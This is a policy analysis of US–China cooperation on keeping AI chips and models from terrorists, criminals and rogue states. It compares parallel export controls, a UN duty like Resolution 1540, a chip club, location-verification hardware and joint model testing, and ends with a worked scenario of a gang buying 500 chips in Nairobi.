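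The commerce ministry said one of its aims was "preventing misuse and abuse". It also described the revision as routine and not directed at any specific country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Beijing was asking other governments to accept the kind of assurance it would reject from Washington a month later.

#### Could Beijing use them against third parties?

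China has most of the legal powers it would need. CSIS counts at least five laws since 2020 that have built up its economic security tools. Its Export Control Law lets it require a licence for unlisted goods whose use might endanger China's security or interests. An October 2024 regulation created an equivalent of the US Entity List, and some Chinese controls can now apply to particular countries or reach abroad. The Netherlands, Japan and other American allies have fewer such powers. Beijing could forbid sales of Huawei chips to a militia in a third state, or make a Shenzhen trader account for its H100s, without new legislation.

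The draft is weaker evidence of motive. It exempts open-weight models that are already public, so a group that wants a powerful Chinese model can download one. A European carmaker would need approval to install a closed Chinese model in its own data centre. That requirement protects Chinese technology from competitors but does little about terrorists. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times gave a similar justification, saying that China had to prevent the outflow of core technologies now that it exports as well as imports them.

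The size threshold is also a poor measure of misuse risk. DeepSeek-V3 has far fewer than 2 trillion parameters, and smaller models keep improving. The alternative test, world-leading capability, comes closer to measuring danger, but models that fall short of it can still help someone attack a hospital.

In July the commerce ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about a stricter policy that would stop foreign users from downloading the weights of China's best models. Companies warned that tighter controls would slow innovation and drive away foreign customers, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). The open-source exemption suggests that their argument prevailed, at least for now.

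The simplified licensing for open-source exports may be the provision that most affects non-state actors. If it requires a company to apply before publishing a new model's weights, officials could ask for tests of the model's biological and hacking capabilities and block the release of the most dangerous models. No American agency has that power over American open-weight models. Beijing could then restrict the models that small groups use, though it has not said it would.

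### Reasons to join

Beijing's most straightforward motive for joining is fear of attack at home. Hundreds of millions of people in China pay by phone, so a gang with AI tools could do a great deal of damage there. The chair's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries' work against telecom and online fraud had brought good results and could go further.

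Some Chinese scholars would make misuse by non-state actors the first subject of cooperation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls it "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation" and suggests starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Her specific measures include protecting agreed categories of critical infrastructure, making the two countries' labels for AI-generated content compatible, and cooperating against fraud. She does not propose limits on selling chips, and a supplier regime would go considerably further than the measures she lists.

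Status is another reason for Beijing to join. China entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group 29 years after its founding, when other countries had already written the rules, and it could not get into the missile regime. As a founder of an AI regime, it could help draft the control list and block later additions it disliked. Beijing has shown that it wants such a role by launching the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. But it can also seek influence through that organisation instead of joining an American-designed group.

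The missile bargain of 2000 suggests that Beijing might also join to win relief from American controls. Washington has so far refused to discuss chips in the AI talks, which removes much of this incentive. Beijing may also want relief less than outsiders assume. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, and Chinese officials had slowed deliveries. The officials may care more about chipmaking equipment, which would help China stop depending on American chips altogether.

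### Reasons to stay out

By joining, China would accept as legitimate the tools it calls coercion. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, supports exchanges on safety incidents and model testing methods, as long as they are reciprocal. But she says China would not accept being drawn into "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". She also says that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI", a warning she extends to open-source models and cloud services.

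Cai's objection covers much of what American proposals involve. A cloud customer check written in Washington is a compliance framework, and a limit on open-weight releases would treat open models as a security matter. Her insistence on reciprocity might be easier to meet. Chinese officials could check American users of Chinese clouds the same way American officials check Chinese users of American clouds, although American companies would presumably dislike it.

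Beijing would also be reluctant to let a rival government see customer records, and the two sides already distrust each other's software. Xiao writes that a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude. Semafor notes that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. If the two countries cannot agree to let each other's experts examine a model, they will find it harder to share customer lists.

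China might lose more in markets and goodwill. Chinese companies have won users across Asia, Africa and Latin America partly by giving models away. A regime that restricted the most capable releases would reduce that appeal, and one that refused chips to particular developing countries would make China a party to the restrictions it has criticised at the UN. Cai argues that AI governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers. Sun (2026) likewise insists in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that cooperation is not meant to build "any form of a 'G2' model".

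Beijing could manage some of this. It already refuses to sell many goods to North Korea under UN resolutions, and few governments accuse it of betraying the developing world. It would have more trouble explaining restrictions based only on an agreement with Washington.

### American doubts

Sceptics in Washington suspect that Beijing would use talks about terrorists to loosen the chip controls. Others distrust the talks altogether, including Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who told Semafor he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details, so opinion does not divide along party lines.

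The suspicion about chips has some basis. Xiao writes that talks would go better if governments avoided "additional rounds of sanctions or technology restrictions immediately preceding a dialogue". Her advice is addressed to both sides, but in practice it would mostly restrain Washington. With a summit every two months or so, American officials who followed it would rarely have a chance to issue a new control. Trump's suggestion that the Commerce Department may have held back over Megaspeed shows how Washington could show such restraint without making any formal concession.

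Events in 2026 give the sceptics less support. On 8 September, 12 days before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. In October Washington ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The rule on rented chips followed in November. Beijing protested each time but kept talking. The controls are tighter now than when Bessent announced the dialogue in May. Perhaps Chinese officials are being patient, but so far the talks have not brought them any visible relief.

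But attending meetings requires little of Beijing, and it has suspended more substantial cooperation before. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks and cooperation against drug trafficking, both of which served its own interests. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A supplier regime that depended on refusal notices from Beijing could lose them in the next such crisis, even if Chinese officials were worried about terrorism.

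China would therefore most likely join arrangements that name terrorist or criminal uses, apply equally to China and the United States, and leave enforcement to each government. It would probably refuse to help administer a list that contained its own companies. The case that matters most for third states falls between these two. It is an agreement to keep chips from North Korea and Iran while the United States continued to withhold them from China. Beijing has accepted similar terms for nuclear goods, but it needs chips far more than it needs those goods.

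### What would settle the disagreement

The optimists and the sceptics expect different behaviour from Beijing in several situations that could arise fairly soon.

| Event | What the optimists would expect | What the sceptics would expect |
|---|---|---|
| China finishes its export catalogue | Officials test open-weight models for misuse before release | Open releases stay exempt, whatever the models can do |
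| Washington offers an agreement limited to terrorists and criminals | Beijing accepts with chip controls unchanged | Beijing makes relief from chip controls a condition |
| A Chinese trader resells H100s to North Korea | China prosecutes without being offered anything | China acts only as part of a bargain |
| Washington issues another chip control | The incident channel keeps working | Beijing suspends it |

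A demand for relief from chip controls would be only weak evidence that Beijing was insincere, since a government that truly feared terrorists might still ask for something in return for helping, as American negotiators would. Accepting a narrow agreement without any relief would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, because Beijing would be giving up leverage for the agreement's stated aim.

As long as the same chip controls cover both Iran and China, a Chinese refusal to help enforce them could mean that Beijing does not care about Iran's access to AI, or simply that it will not enforce rules against itself. American officials could tell the difference by offering a control on third states that exempted Chinese buyers, then watching whether Chinese customs officers stopped banned shipments.

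## What arrangements could keep the two purposes apart?

The United States and China could deny dangerous users access to AI without settling their own dispute over chips, but the present export rules are a poor basis for doing so because they treat Iranian and Chinese buyers much alike. The alternatives differ mainly in who or what would block access: the two governments acting separately, every government under a UN resolution, a group of chip-exporting states, or a mechanism inside the chip. A more modest option would not involve chips.

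### Parallel national controls

Under parallel controls, the United States and China would agree on a short list of users and uses to restrict, and each would then apply it to its own exports. American officials would license Nvidia's sales, and Chinese officials would license Huawei's. A Shenzhen trader who wanted to resell H100s abroad would have to satisfy both governments. The arrangement would not require a treaty or a joint office.

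Both governments already have most of the law they would need. Part 744 of the US export regulations covers sales to designated terrorists and to weapons programmes. Article 12 of China's Export Control Law similarly requires a licence for any goods, listed or not, that the exporter knows or ought to know could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or commit terrorism. But neither government has promised the other that it will apply these provisions to AI chips or rented computing, and they have no routine way to tell each other which buyers they have refused.

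The nearest precedent is drug control. In May 2019 China banned unlicensed trade in all fentanyl-type drugs, as Washington had asked. Direct shipments to the United States fell, but Mexican gangs made more of the drug themselves from Chinese ingredients. In November 2025 China's commerce ministry began requiring licences to export 13 of those ingredients to the United States, Canada and Mexico. Beijing has therefore already restricted exports by destination to counter criminals in a third state, under its own law and while American chip controls stayed in place. But it did so as part of a deal in which Washington halved a tariff, and it had suspended drug cooperation in 2022 over Taiwan, which suggests that parallel controls are as easy to stop as to start.

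The weakest point of separate American and Chinese controls is that a refusal by one country can hand the sale to the other's exporters. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group deal with this by notifying each other of refusals, and Washington and Beijing could exchange a narrower notice that gave only the buyer's name, the goods and the date. Even that would tell each government whom the other's intelligence agencies suspect. Trade statistics would show a large flow of servers to a country with few data centres, but they would not reveal one small sale.

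### A duty on every state

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is the main rule against non-state actors obtaining weapons of mass destruction. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the network that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had used to sell centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution binds every UN member, including those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments may not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain them. They must also control the export, transit and financing of "related materials".

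In UN Security Council Resolution 1540, "related materials" includes technology on national control lists that could help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States put AI chips on its control list partly because they can help design nuclear weapons, so a lawyer could argue that the resolution already applies to an H100 on its way to a terrorist laboratory. The argument would not extend to ransomware or fraud, which would require a new Council resolution.

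China's record here is encouraging. It voted for Resolution 1540 after the United States dropped an explicit reference to intercepting ships. In November 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Security Council unanimously renewed the mandate of the resolution's oversight committee for ten years. A resolution about non-state actors does not require Russia or China to accept limits on any government's own AI.

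Enforcement is much weaker. States must have "appropriate effective" controls, which the resolution does not define, and they report on their own progress to a committee with a handful of experts and no power to punish. More than 180 have reported at least once, but a report can describe a law that nobody enforces. The states that Qi worries about, which lack the capacity to police small groups, would have the same duty as the United States but little more ability to carry it out than they do now. Resolution 1540 also built on treaties that had already banned biological and chemical weapons, and an AI resolution would have no equivalent treaties to build on.

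### Who counts as a rogue

Parallel controls and a UN resolution both depend on the two governments agreeing whom to refuse. If the list includes states, they probably won't.

North Korea is the easiest case because China voted for sanctions on it as recently as 2017. But in May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American proposal for more sanctions, and in March 2024 China abstained when Russia ended the panel of experts that monitored the existing ones. Beijing might therefore agree to name North Korea as a target while resisting outside checks on whether Chinese companies complied.

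Iran is a harder case because the United States is still funding a war against it, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). China disputes the legality of the restored UN sanctions on Iran and bought most of the country's oil exports before the war. Russia is harder still because Beijing treats it as a partner and Moscow can veto any Security Council list.

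Beijing would have its own nominations. In July 2025 the commerce ministry put eight Taiwanese companies and institutes on its export control list, which bars Chinese firms from selling them dual-use goods. Washington sells weapons to Taiwan and would not agree to treat Taiwan's defence industry as a rogue actor.

One reply to this objection is to leave states off the list. For terrorists, the two governments could start with the UN sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, which a Security Council committee maintains by consensus. For criminals, they could use the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, to which both belong. It defines an organized criminal group as a structured group of three or more people who act together over a period of time to commit serious crimes for gain.

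Some disputes over who counts as a terrorist would remain. China blocked a UN listing for Masood Azhar, the leader of a Pakistani militant group, for about a decade before dropping its objection in 2019. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that Beijing considers a major threat, from one of its own terrorism lists. The United States, unlike the UN, treats Hezbollah and several Latin American drug cartels as terrorist organisations. Ahmed al-Sharaa became Syria's president while still on the UN list, and China abstained when the Security Council removed him in November 2025.

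These disputes concern borderline cases. Neither government wants Islamic State to have a capable hacking model, and they could deny access to the groups they agree on without settling the disputed cases. But the list would leave out many of the users Washington fears most. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which excludes a hacker employed by the North Korean army. Washington would have to keep its own controls on Iran and Russia, and Beijing would continue to reject those controls.

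### A club with chips as the reward

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes using access to chips as an incentive instead of relying on a list of enemies. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety and security standards for the largest training runs and check that governments enforced them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, exporting states would not sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets a similar condition for nuclear exports.

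Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity number, and its seller reports every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to begin.
2. Auditors make random visits. If a chip is missing, the last registered holder is responsible.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the hardware, such as location checks.
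4. Members stop selling advanced chips to countries outside the agreement.

The agreement would cover few goods. Belfield and co-authors estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips. It would also need few founding members, since the United States and its partners control the main steps in production. Members would have a continuing reason to comply because chips go out of date within a few years.

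China could join on the same terms as anyone else. Belfield concedes that Beijing might still see the scheme as hostile, but argues that it would improve on controls that give China no way to regain access. That argument was stronger in 2024, when Belfield wrote, than after BIS began considering H200 sales case by case. The proposal's advantage is that China could gain access by meeting a published standard, while BIS can change its licensing policy at any time.

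The bargain's weak point is that Washington might not honour it. BIS has justified its controls partly as a way to preserve an American lead, which a compliant China with unlimited chips would threaten. Congress may also remove the reward for compliance. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders in both chambers have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. During that time, China could not earn an exception through safeguards unless Congress created one.

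If China stayed out of the club, it would probably attack it as economic coercion, as it attacked the November 2026 rule on rented chips, and governments that failed to meet the standard might agree. Belfield accepts that the agreement could, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, divide states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not, and expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it.

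### Chips that report where they are

Hardware could do some of the checking that governments can't do or won't trust each other to do. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after they are first exported. Supporters of location checks want each chip to report where it is.

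The best-developed method relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip.
2. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back. Without the key, no other machine can produce the right answer.
4. The server measures how long the reply took and calculates how far away the chip could be.
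5. Other servers repeat the test to narrow down the area.

Signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and they have to make the journey twice:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor and the server is in Singapore. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. If smugglers had taken the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. They could delay the reply, which would make the chip seem farther away, but they could not speed it up to make the chip seem nearer.

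A fast reply is therefore good evidence of a chip's location, while a slow one might only mean a congested network. A chip that doesn't reply at all could be in a warehouse, under repair or in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might also extract a chip's key and then answer from a machine in the right place. They propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead, and their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

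Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared several ways of locating a chip, including satellite positioning, video inspections and inventory software. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only signal timing and physical inspections were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. Feldgoise sees serious limitations in signal timing, however, and expects it to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs rather than stop smuggling.

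#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is another of the three bills attached to the defence bill. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted a version in June that gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent to any foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to "destinations of concern". The requirement would apply to chips sent to Germany or Kenya as much as to those sent to Malaysia, so the bill comes closer to separability in law than most of BIS's chip rules.

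The bill would not necessarily require tracking. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as options. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, quotes a March committee version that leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman points out that it calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which would let an owner move chips before the auditors arrived. That version would also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was in a permitted place, after they had time to check or repair it.

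The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign cloud companies specialising in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures before Congress would pass.

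#### Why a safeguard can look like a back door

The parts that let a chip check its location could also serve as a back door, a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system or control it. These parts are a key the owner can't read, protected software the owner can't change, and a connection to servers that someone else runs. An engineer could use them to slow the chip down or switch it off. The owner has to trust the manufacturer that the software only checks location, and a foreign government has to consider that the manufacturer may be obeying secret orders.

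American proposals give Beijing some reason to worry. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats location checks as separate from remote control but suggests that regulators might in future lock or throttle chips in restricted places. Belfield describes a chip that needs a regularly renewed digital certificate and slows down or stops without it. Hendrycks and colleagues want firmware that could disable chips in the wrong country.

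China reacted before Congress had passed anything. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American experts' view that tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) also mentioned Cotton's bill. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips contain no back doors (Fortune 2025). Security may not have been Beijing's only motive, because it also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

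In July 2026, after news that the three bills would go into the defence bill, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected "inserting negative content about China into the draft legislation". The spokesperson, as quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), did not distinguish the tracking bill from the two that would restrict sales. Beijing has little reason to do so, since Congress is considering the three as a package.

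The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that fears of surveillance are unfounded because companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. But Rehman notes that the March version would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. And from Beijing's point of view, having an American company hold the data would do little to keep it from BIS, because the company must report to BIS.

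#### Hardware two rivals might trust

In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival governments could trust the same device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A separate security processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove how the chip had behaved, or enforce agreed rules on it, without the owner having to show its data to inspectors.

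Publishing the design might not be enough. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. Outsiders could read the whole design of one of them, DES, but could not tell whether the agency's changes were malicious. Many years later, cryptographers found that the changes had strengthened the cipher against a form of attack that was secret when they were made, although the agency had also favoured a short key.

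Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own security processor. Both processors would check the same instructions, and the device would lock if their results differed, so neither side could use a back door in its own part without the other's agreement. In their example, doubling the parts might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Britain and Norway did something comparable when they jointly built equipment for checking nuclear warheads without revealing the warheads' design, but they are allies.

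Inspectors would also need to watch the factories. If they took apart one finished device in every thousand, the chance of finding at least one from a sabotaged batch would be:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of sabotaged devices

That is 63% for 1,000 devices and 39% for 500. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of computing power outside the system, which they designed to govern the most powerful models.

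The main weakness of location checks is that they show where a chip is but not who is using it. The main weakness of flexHEGs is that they would take a long time to put in place, because rivals who can't yet exchange even a model for testing would have to open their chip designs and factories to each other.

### Leaving chips out

The two governments could leave export controls unchanged and cooperate on the models. They could agree on minimum security for model weights and share tests for whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If an AI company closed a gang's accounts, its government could warn the other government about the gang's methods. The 2026 dialogue and incident channel are a small start.

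The closest precedent is the cyber agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. Each government promised to answer the other's requests for help with cybercrime and not to steal commercial secrets through hacking. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions fell, although the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

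The agreement's history suggests that this kind of cooperation is easier to announce than to sustain. Sharing the information can also be dangerous, because a report of an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers as much as it helps defenders. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that Chinese state hackers benefit from this rule. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. Each side would probably hold back its most useful reports.

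If China promised to test open-weight models and block the release of any above an agreed level of danger, the United States could check compliance without inspections in China. Chip controls lack this advantage. Anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat the tests, as British and American government testers already do with Chinese models. The United States could not, however, check how well Chinese companies protected their closed models.

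### The designs compared

| Design | Does it work without naming China? | Does it need China's enforcement? | Can compliance be checked? | What must each side give up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national controls | Yes, if the list contains only groups and uses | Yes, for Huawei's chips and for resale from China | Large flows only, through trade data | US: some intelligence about buyers. China: some sales and its tolerance of resale |
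| A UN duty like Resolution 1540 | Yes | Yes, along with everyone else's | Poorly, because states report on themselves | US: a text of its own choosing. China: some privacy about its export controls |
| A chip club | On paper, though China would be the most important country outside it | Yes, once Huawei has chips to spare | Fairly well at large sites, through a registry and audits | US: the right to refuse a compliant China. China: secrecy about its data centres |
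| Location checks and flexHEGs | Yes, since every exported chip could carry them | Not for American chips, but yes for Chinese ones | Well for location; for use, only with flexHEGs | US: sole control of the design, if China is to trust it. China: chips free of foreign oversight |
| Cooperation on models only | Yes | Yes, over Chinese AI developers | Well for open models, poorly for closed ones | US: some testing methods and threat reports. China: the same, and its companies' freedom to release any model |

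The answers in the second column are less reassuring than they look, because four of the designs could avoid naming China without removing the rules that already name it.

### Five hundred chips in Nairobi

Suppose a ransomware gang sets up a software company in Nairobi and orders 500 H100s, which would cost $12.5 million to $15 million at $25,000 to $30,000 each. Few gangs would need that many. BIS's rule on rented chips would not apply to such a company. A Chinese distributor offers about 850 of Huawei's Ascend chips, which together provide the same computing power.

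With parallel controls, the order would probably go through if the gang had hidden its ownership well, because the company would not be on anyone's list. An alert American seller might notice that a new software firm was paying $15 million in advance and ask BIS, which could refuse the sale. The gang would then turn to the Chinese distributor, and would fail there only if BIS had told Beijing about the refusal and Chinese officials had acted on it.

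A resolution like 1540 would require Kenya to make the purchase a crime and check what came through its ports, which would help prosecutors after an attack. To stop the purchase beforehand, Kenyan officials would have to identify the owners of a company after the sellers had already failed to do so.

In Belfield's club, the outcome would depend on whether Kenya had joined. If it had, the 500 chips would go into the registry and the company would have to account for them, so the gang would run some risk of a random audit. If Kenya had not joined, American sellers could not supply it in large quantities, but 500 chips might fall below the limit, because Belfield does not want to restrict small-scale computing. If China had stayed out, Huawei could sell to the gang whether or not Kenya had joined.

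A location check would find nothing wrong, because the chips would be in Nairobi, as declared, and would respond promptly to a nearby server. The check would raise an alarm only if the gang moved the chips or sold them to someone in an embargoed country. The Ascends would not report to anyone unless Beijing required it. A flexHEG could in principle block unapproved work, but someone would first have to write a rule that distinguished ransomware development from ordinary programming.

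Cooperation on models might limit which open-weight models the gang could download, though it would not affect either sale. If American and Chinese testers had agreed on a hacking test and Beijing had held back the models that scored highest, the gang would have to use a weaker one. If the gang attacked a hospital in Chengdu first, a prompt warning from Beijing could help hospitals in Chicago prepare.
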